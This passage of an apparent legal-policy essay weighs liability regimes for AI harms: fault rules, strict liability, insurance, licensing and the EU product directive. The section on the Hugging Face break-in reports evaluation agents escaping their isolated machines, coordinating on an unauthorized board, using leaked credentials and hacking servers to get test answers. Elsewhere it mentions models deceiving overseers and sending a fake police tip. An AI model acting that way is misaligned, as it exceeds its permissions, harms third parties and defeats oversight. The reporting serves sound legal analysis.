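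The draft would leave room for state laws like the institute's. Jacobs called the proposal a floor for the states and not a ceiling in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Others have wanted Congress to stop the states from acting. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, favored a federal moratorium because he thought differing state liability rules would hurt smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) set out to rebut that view. The catastrophic harm bill largely avoids Frazier's problem, since few small developers can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

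The Trump administration supports developer liability too, but under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, argue that current liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak and that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that state tort law could provide a basis for suits over such harm, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

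### The reckless assembler

One objection to the catastrophic harm bill is that it excuses the person who may have been most careless. E could connect capable models to a payment system, remove every approval step, leave the system running for weeks, and still owe nothing under the bill.

The institute answers that the act adds a new basis for suing developers without removing any existing claim. The victims could still sue E for negligence and bring product liability or other claims against anyone in the chain where state law allows. Making E strictly liable as well would gain them almost nothing, because E could pay so little and would probably lose a negligence case anyway.

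This answer is less convincing when the assembler is rich. Suppose that a large bank, instead of E, assembles the system and disables the safeguards, and that one of the system's models comes from a frontier developer. The victims can collect all their damages from the developer without proving fault, so they have little reason to sue the bank. The bill lets the developer recover shares only from other frontier developers, and voids any contract that would make the bank cover the developer's liability under the act. The developer's best hope would be a claim against the bank under ordinary state contribution rules, which would require showing that the bank was also liable to the victims.

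A developer in C's position could still protect itself by refusing dangerous customers, monitoring use and cutting off access, but a developer that has released its weights can do none of these. Making it pay for the bank's recklessness might persuade it not to release the next model, but would do little to make the bank more careful.

A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The bank would have a reason to keep its safeguards on, but its victims would have to prove recklessness, which is harder than proving ordinary carelessness.

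## The case for ordinary fault rules and the deployer's responsibility

A bank that strips the approval steps from an AI system and causes a disaster has been careless, and courts already hold careless parties liable. Many opponents of new liability rules argue from this that whoever runs or deploys a system should be judged by the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and that the companies that supplied its parts should be liable only if they were careless too.

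Courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge in New York harbor. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L the size of the loss. Suppose E could have approved every payment and command by hand for $10,000 worth of time, and that this would have removed a 1-in-50,000 chance of the $2 billion loss. The expected harm was $40,000, so E was negligent in skipping the approvals. Courts rarely have such figures, so they make the comparison roughly.

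E could not escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the system did. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable. Liability depends on whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its deployer takes on. They cite a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI hiring software had acted as an agent of the employers who used it, so existing law can sometimes apply to a supplier as well.

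### Why start with the deployer

A general model has too many uses for its developer to foresee them all. The same model may draft a school essay or move money, and only the deployer knows which accounts it can access and whether anyone is supervising it. The Fulcrum's policy brief *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* reports another argument, that holding developers liable for every use would be ruinously expensive and could push AI development to countries with weaker rules.

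Supporters of fault rules also point to open research. A university laboratory that publishes a model's weights earns nothing from them and cannot recall them. Under a fault rule, a laboratory that tests the model and describes its weaknesses can expect not to be liable if a stranger later misuses it. Under strict liability, it could be liable despite those precautions, so its best protection would be not to publish. People who think some models are too dangerous to release would welcome that result, but a strict rule without a capability threshold would also discourage harmless releases.

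The argument from context is weakest when a model does something its deployer did not ask for and could not have detected. If A's model had a hidden tendency to deceive, E's knowledge of the bank accounts would not have helped much.

### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant meant or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could avoid such rules by handing the work to software, which has no intentions in the human sense. They would treat an AI program as the agent of a human or company, its principal, and apply objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind. The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires proof that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain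 and use a program would instead have to meet a standard of reasonableness.

They argue that rules about state of mind exist largely to protect human freedom, which a program does not have. A journalist who could be sued for every honest mistake would publish less, so American law requires a public figure to prove that the journalist published a false report knowingly or recklessly.

Ayres and Balkin would hold a principal responsible for harm its agent does on its behalf, for careless training or supervision, and for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks for others. In the running case, E is the principal and C hosts a planner. A could be liable for breaching its duty as a designer, which in their view includes guarding against foreseeable misuse. They also think the law should examine the choice to use AI in the first place, which partly answers Weil's complaint that negligence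 courts ignore that choice.

However, their article defends fault only in part. The objective standard might be negligence, strict liability or the highest duty of care, depending on what the law would demand of a human in the same role, because nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with a program.

That principle is hardest to apply to the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employer chose and supervised them carefully. The employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no duties to break, so a court that applied the rule literally could not hold the principal liable. It could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been at fault. But a principal who had taken every care would then still have to pay, which for the principal is strict liability. If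 the court asks only whether the principal was careful, the rule adds nothing to negligence.

### Software's liability wall

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks developers are much more exposed to liability than they realize. In a 2025 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he describes a "liability wall" that protects software because most tort law concerns physical harm, lawyers struggle to say what reasonable care means for a programmer, and user agreements disclaim most of the remaining liability. This protection has begun to weaken. For example, a federal appeals court let a suit go ahead against Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was driving.

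Ball wants to protect innovation but thinks relying on the status quo is risky, because judges built modern strict liability largely without legislators and could extend it to AI. One compromise he offers is negligence with a safe harbor, in which industry or a standards body would set best practices and companies that met them would be protected from suits. A company could still ignore the practices and rely on its own precautions and insurance.

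His more adventurous idea would let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between an AI company and its customers, in return for a shield against tort claims. A commenter on the essay objected that the hard cases involve a careless developer and an injured stranger who have no contract with each other. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but E's victims would have had no say in the amount. Ball also excludes catastrophes from the scheme and concedes that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them.

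Judges may also get help from the American Law Institute, the body of lawyers and scholars behind the *Restatements*. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The institute chose to write principles, which recommend rules, rather than a restatement, which summarizes settled case law. That choice is some evidence against the claim that existing law is enough, since courts have decided few AI cases to summarize. But it fits the view that courts can adapt old rules to AI without waiting for Congress.

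### The White House position

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for federal AI law. According to The Fulcrum, the framework asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Existing agencies, rather than a new regulator, would oversee AI.

By the autumn the emphasis had changed. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable "for what they build and generate". On October 9, just after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm. Eastland adds that Trump has turned down new safeguards but wants the Justice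 Department to intervene if models get out of control.

These positions are compatible if a person who misuses a model pays for the misuse and the developer pays when the model goes wrong unprompted. E's case falls between the two, because E gave the system an ordinary goal but removed the approval steps and left. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

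### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether existing law is enough. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, on machines that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

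OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents got out. The agents found that an internal server for software packages could store notes for other agents and fetch web pages on their behalf. Agents stuck on the test then began looking for answers elsewhere. On July 10 one of them collected 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally made public. Over the next two days agents exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, ran commands on dozens of its servers and gained complete control of one. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those the agents discussed. Most agents already had the right answer but expected the grader to check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

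Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. The company later said that five customer datasets had been accessed. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI says a security alert on July 19 led its staff to the connection, but *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

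Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the hack on a message board nobody had authorized. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of METR's figures, more than 1,200 agents used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 carried out the attack.

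A negligence claim against OpenAI looks strong. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant these findings were. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the agents' activity crashed the package server on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and the agents were back online by July 8. Pausing an evaluation costs little compared with a break-in at another company, so OpenAI would struggle to show that it took reasonable care under the *Carroll Towing* formula.

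This supports the view that fault rules can deal with autonomous agents, but the facts were unusually favorable. OpenAI had built and run the system, stored the agents' written reasoning and published much of it. In E's case, the evidence would be spread among five parties, one of them a volunteer. Even Hugging Face could have difficulty recovering its losses, which were probably mostly the cost of investigation and repair, because American courts often refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss.

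### Why the hacking law and the employer rule fit badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and lets some victims sue. The Act fits Hugging Face's complaint better than negligence does, except that no person at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. OpenAI says the agents took actions "that no human directed".

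The agents' records contain something close to intent. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." If a human hacker had written that, it would be damning evidence of intent. But the hacking statute applies to persons, and a court would be reluctant to extend a criminal law to software, even though Ayres and Balkin's presumption would supply the missing intent. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law could leave nobody liable. He is probably right about the hacking statute, but a careless company can still be liable for negligence.

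Another difficulty with the employer rule is that a court would have to decide whose purposes a piece of software was serving. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit to serve its purposes, but not for those they commit while pursuing their own. An employee who hacked a rival to finish an assigned task would arguably be serving the employer, and most of the agents' conduct looks like that. But one agent recorded that the group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" activity.

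### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, avoided these problems when he sued OpenAI on November 16, because neither of his legal claims depends on whether software can intend anything. One is for unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, an old action against interference with rights that a community shares. He still argues much as a negligence plaintiff would. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment.

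Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. He is seeking court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of profits, restitution, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts might count violations differently, such as one for each person a statement misled. The orders probably matter more than the penalties.

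OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In a negligence case this would be only a partial defense. Following common practice is evidence of care, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios even though most of the industry did the same.

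The state brought the suit, and it won't necessarily compensate Hugging Face. Florida's attorney general went further in June, in a case about the risks ChatGPT poses to the public. His claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026), so a Florida court may be the first to rule on whether those doctrines apply to OpenAI's models. Neither state's case is likely to reach a verdict soon.

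### Bills to fill the gap

Senators have proposed several ways of writing these duties into federal law. None of the three below has been enacted.

| Proposal | Developer pays if it | Deployer pays if it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | was careless in design or warnings, broke an express promise, or distributed a defective product | substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, or the developer cannot pay or be sued | Proposed in 2025 |
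| Trump America AI Act, liability provisions | was negligent, broke a warranty, or is strictly liable for the product | substantially modified or deliberately misused the system | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking ability | deployed an agent recklessly and it hacked someone | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley wrote the AI LEAD Act. It counts financial injury as harm, which would help a victim like Hugging Face. Although it calls developers strictly liable for defective products, a claimant who challenges a system's design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving carelessness. Ball notes that American product law has tended toward this approach since 1998.

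The bill also measures a defect at the time of "sale or distribution". The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed. As a deployer, OpenAI would be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Hugging Face might therefore recover nothing under the bill and have to rely on state law.

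The AI LEAD Act also reverses the order of responsibility that the fault camp prefers. A court must dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer is present and able to pay, unless the deployer modified or misused the system. E would probably not qualify for dismissal, because the bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who designs or produces an AI system, even for personal use. If developer and deployer both contributed, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable", but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Read literally, this is several liability, so A would owe only its own share and the victims would bear E's.

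Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the Trump America AI Act two days before the White House framework. Its liability provisions closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), developer and deployer would be jointly and severally liable wherever both contributed to the harm, and contracts could not unreasonably limit what they owe. Despite its name, Blackburn's draft is much harder on developers than the White House framework.

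Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act after the Hugging Face break-in. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that developers and operators would face civil and criminal liability for hacking. Accounts differ on what a victim would have to show against a developer. Stanciuc describes a failure to set reasonable limits, which sounds like negligence, while Roll Call describes reckless design. Trahan's CLAIM Act would be tougher on developers than either standard, since Stanciuc reports that it would make them responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

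The Hawley-Murphy bill comes closest to filling the gap in the hacking law, since neither of its standards requires anyone to have intended the intrusion. It would not help E's victims if the $2 billion loss came from bad trades or a crashed payment system. If the loss came from hacking, the criminal provisions would give E, who cannot pay, a reason to keep the approval steps.

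## The case for licensing and compulsory insurance first

Damages and criminal penalties come after the harm, and Aguirre does not rely on them for the worst cases. He writes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" and that AI needs an agency that can refuse permission, as aviation and medicine already have.

His licensing scheme would sort AI systems by how many of his three properties they are strong in. If a system is strong in two, the developer would have to register the training with a national authority, then get a safety case and independent audits approved before release. If it is strong in all three, the developer would need approval before training began, and release would require a guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm and a kill switch that nobody can remove.

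In the running case, Aguirre's licensing scheme reaches further than his liability rule. A might escape strict liability because its model took only 6×10^25 operations to train, but below the caps the licensing tiers depend on what a system can do. If A's model is strong in all three properties, A would need permission to train it and would probably never get permission to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them can delete a kill switch. Aguirre would give open-weight models no exemption, and would have assessors assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. If A had not published the weights, E would have had no such model to download. But the authority would have to judge a model's abilities before the model exists, which is difficult.

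### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Until an authority has such powers, tort law applies by default. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that its role should be to fill that gap. They see real strengths in lawsuits, because a court can judge a company's precautions after the technology has changed, and companies may find it harder to influence the courts of fifty states than a single agency. But if they had to choose between regulation and tort law, they would probably choose regulation.

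Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that the core problem is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Liability makes them pay, and other policies can deal with what it misses. The table lists some of the smaller disagreements.

| Doubt raised by van der Merwe and colleagues | Weil's answer |
|---|---|
| Cases take years, and most settle before a court can clarify the law | A legislature can set the rules early, and companies respond to the liability they expect |
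| The companies that most underestimate the danger will press ahead fastest | Compulsory insurance brings in a more cautious party |
| Strict liability could discourage useful innovation | It discourages only work whose risks exceed its benefits, and subsidies can reward the wider benefits |
| Judges and juries lack technical expertise | Strict liability spares them the question of reasonable care |
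| Courts cannot compensate for harms such as election interference | He agrees |

Weil's answers on delay and overconfidence are good, but both require legislation, so his plan depends on lawmakers almost as much as regulation does.

The two sides differ more seriously over catastrophes. A company that would go bankrupt from a $10 billion disaster loses no more from a $1 trillion one, so the prospect of damages gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Van der Merwe and colleagues would address this with rules that apply before any harm occurs. Weil would make companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system recruits patients for a drug trial by deception and hides this from its supervisors, and 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost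 of $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness. A legislature could drop that requirement but not the constitutional limit. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates of disasters that never happened would vary widely, and that companies might see hiring good lawyers as a safer investment than making their systems safer. Weil's best reply is that regulators have to estimate the same risks earlier, before anyone has seen the system fail. He concedes that his scheme works badly if catastrophes are likely to come without warning.

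Weil also doubts that regulators could write adequate rules for an unsolved technical problem, since rules can enforce established practices but only strict liability would push a company to look for better ones. This argument is persuasive against a checklist of required practices but less so against Aguirre's license, which would require proof of safety and leave the method to the developer. If nobody can supply that proof, the license becomes a ban, which Aguirre accepts.

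Ramakrishnan has since become more critical of tort law. In 2024 he and his co-authors warned that a company worried about negligence suits might avoid investigating its own models, because its test reports could help a plaintiff. OpenAI's records of its agents' conduct have already made the case against the company easier. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects and wants government institutions or neutral experts to investigate frontier models before harm occurs. Strict liability would reduce the problem, since a company that must pay however careful it was gains less from staying ignorant.

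### How insurance brings the cost forward

Both sides see promise in compulsory insurance, and E's case shows why. At the 1-in-50,000 chance of disaster assumed earlier, the risk of losing $50,000 in a lawsuit costs E one dollar on average, while approving the system's actions by hand would cost $10,000.

Suppose the law forbids anyone to run such a system without $2 billion of cover. An insurer that would have to pay the whole loss must charge at least $40,000 for the risk of running without approvals, plus its own costs and a margin for uncertainty. If E approves actions by hand, the premium falls by that $40,000, and E saves $30,000 after the cost of approving them. If E can't afford the premium, the system never runs. This works only if the insurer can check that E keeps the approval steps, and checking one amateur's computer might cost more than the premium brings in.

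It is also unclear who should have to buy the policy. The law could require E to buy it, as it does drivers, but there is no register of scaffolds as there is of cars. C could buy cover for everything its customers do and add the cost to its prices. D could demand proof of insurance before renting out a computer. If A had to buy the policy, it would need to find the money before release to cover whatever strangers might later do with its model, which earns it nothing.

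Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy unless an insurer agreed to cover it or its investors put up the capital instead. The requirement would apply to A if its model were dangerous enough, however little computation it used. But liability insurance pays only what the insured party owes. If the law requires fault and A was careful, A's insurer owes E's victims nothing. An insurance mandate therefore does little for them without a strict liability rule.

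### What insurers offer now

No insurer is likely to sell E a $2 billion policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies written specifically for AI currently cover at most $50 million, one-fortieth of the loss. As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from ordinary policies that did not mention AI and whose premiums did not account for it.

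Insurers have begun to remove the accidental cover for AI in general business liability policies. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from these policies. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This exclusion could hurt E's victims even if E were insured, because the insurer could blame A's model and refuse to pay. Without good logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a setup mistake. Deliberate damage is harder still to insure because it is not random, and *The Insurability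 Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists randomness of loss first among its criteria for what insurers can cover.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes one such standard, so it has a commercial interest in that forecast.

### The nuclear bargain

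The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability. Under the current version, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If AI had the same arrangement, E's victims would receive $500 million from insurers and $1.5 billion from the AI industry.

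*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this regime to frontier developers. They would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for those events, which would reduce litigation and keep several companies from having to insure the same loss. US nuclear law reaches a similar result by having the plant operator's insurance pay for anyone a court holds liable, and by making operators give up most defenses after a serious accident.

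Trout would also cap the developer's liability, since insurers would otherwise charge prohibitive premiums. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above what it could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies cut back their activities rather than take more care. The bankruptcy argument works for a start-up, but Google's parent is worth trillions of dollars, so a $200 billion cap would reduce what it could lose.

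Weil rejects the nuclear model for a different reason. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a liability cap mainly affects who pays after an accident. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He adds that the accompanying regulations, which Congress strengthened in 1974, almost entirely stifled nuclear development. Licensing AI first could have a similar effect, though Aguirre would be content to see that happen to AGI.

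Nuclear insurers also inspect plants and recommend repairs. The industry's own safety body once got a company's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by telling the board and the federal regulator that the two had ignored warnings. Studies of other industries disagree on how much insurers improve safety. Trout thinks AI would resemble nuclear power, because the risks are so large that insurers would have to pool their money. A single pool could fund safety research without rivals benefiting for free, and customers required to buy insurance could not leave to avoid strict inspectors.

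### The state as insurer

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurance, even when pooled, can cover losses only up to tens of billions of dollars. For larger disasters, Trout proposes a compulsory government program in which developers pay a fee for each large training run. If experts saw a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, for example, the government could base the fee on the expected loss of $100 million. Nuclear operators paid similar fees, but the government based them only on a plant's maximum power output, so operating more safely did not lower the fee.

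Trout would get the risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents earn more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. Answering honestly is the best strategy if most other respondents do the same. Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when calculating its fee.

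The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects that several developers support would get larger subsidies. Under the formula he favors, a project that got $1 million from each of four companies would receive $16 million in total, while a project that got $4 million from one company would get no subsidy.

Trout would apply the fee above a threshold of "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. At the 2.5-fold yearly improvement that Aguirre cites, A's training run would count as 1.5×10^26 operations if it took place a year after the baseline. This might bring A into the program, but the fee would still not account for what happens when somebody combines A's model with C's. The government also could not compensate anyone after human extinction, so for that risk the program is in effect a tax meant to change behavior. Weil doubts that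 anyone could measure each developer's contribution to the risk well enough to tax it.

### When insurance costs more than it is worth

Compulsory cover can also cost the people it protects more than it is worth to them. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have insurance. Suppose an AI system injures a patient whose health insurer pays the hospital bill. Under strict liability, the liable company's insurer may have to pay for the same injury, and the public pays for both policies through premiums and higher prices. Even if strict liability makes AI safer, people are worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the extra insurance costs.

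This argument is strongest for common, moderate injuries, which health insurance usually covers. It is weaker for disasters that victims' own policies exclude or only partly cover. It therefore supports limiting strict liability and compulsory insurance to catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill does for liability.

### Court orders to stop

Courts can also act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Anyone who disobeys risks fines or jail. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. In their complaint, the groups promise to halt the companies' "unlawful path to disaster" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

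The suit relies on the same unfair competition law as California's case against OpenAI, and also alleges a public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including developing AGI and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The hacking claim looks stronger, because hacking breaks existing laws and no statute forbids building AGI. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court let an organization meet that test by showing it had spent resources responding to the conduct it was suing over, which may help the nonprofits.

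A judge who granted the request would be deciding national AI policy without a regulator's staff or expertise. Aguirre proposes that legislators specify when courts may issue such orders, which would give the judge a clearer basis for the decision.

Asking a court for an order may have some effect even before the court rules. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, but Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the filing and said it would not resume without further safeguards. The filing may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face break-in.

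An injunction in the San Francisco case would bind only the companies the nonprofits sued. A and C could go on training models, and E's copy of A's model would keep running.

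## Hobbyists and open-source scaffold builders

B earned nothing from the scaffold, and E put the system together at home. Neither would normally face the strict liability that European and American law impose on manufacturers. A company that sells a product containing B's code would face strict liability in Europe, and might in the United States. B and E could still be liable for negligence, like anyone who carelessly injures a stranger.

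### The people behind OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the scaffold that Shapira and colleagues tested, began as developer Peter Steinberger's hobby project, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. FAUN.dev's *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger; Project Moves to Independent Foundation* (2026) dates OpenClaw's first release to November 2025 and gives its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot.

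Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenAI was already sponsoring the project, according to a post by Steinberger reproduced in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*.

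Many other people have added to OpenClaw. OpenClaw Launchpad's *Peter Steinberger*, a page on an unofficial site, lists more than 35,000 forks (copies that other developers can change) and more than 10,700 add-on "skills" on the online marketplace ClawHub. Companies build on it too. The founder of ai.com advertised his service as an easy and secure "implementation of OpenClaw", but Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, found that visitors could so far only reserve a username.

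If an OpenClaw agent injures somebody, the possible defendants include the original author, the foundation, the writer of a skill, the model developer, the company that rented out the machine, a company that sold the finished product, and the person who ran it.

### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A scaffold that changes every few weeks would probably soon come under the new rules.

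The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's own machine or in the cloud, a question that American courts have left open. It counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Victims must prove that a defect in the product caused them damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a court must take into account other products that people will foreseeably connect to it. Warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

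Victims also get help with proof. If a defendant withholds relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm.

This is still narrower than Aguirre's rule, which requires no defect. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. AI developers will probably rely on this defense often, since nobody can list in advance everything a general model might do. Victims could answer that the developer knew such models misbehave, even if it could not have predicted the particular failure. Member states may exclude the defense. Finland will continue to do so, while Germany keeps it for most products.

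Suppose a company, G, sells a household agent that uses C's planner. A defect in the planner makes the agent switch off a heating safety control, causing a fire that does 600,000 euros of damage to a family's home. G is liable for the defective component because G built it in, and C is liable as the component's manufacturer. Their liability is joint and several, so the family can collect the full 600,000 euros from either. C would avoid liability if it proved that the defect was due to G's design or to instructions G had given it. C could not reduce its payment by showing that a hacker had also contributed to the damage.

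The directive covers only some kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of its break-in. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data, but not for property used only for work or for any data used for work. The directive does not cover money that an agent loses, a point ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

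### Free code in a paid product

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Posting such software in a public repository or contributing to it does not by itself put it on the market. Nonprofit organizations that supply it are normally outside the directive too. The supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes users' personal data for any purpose beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other programs.

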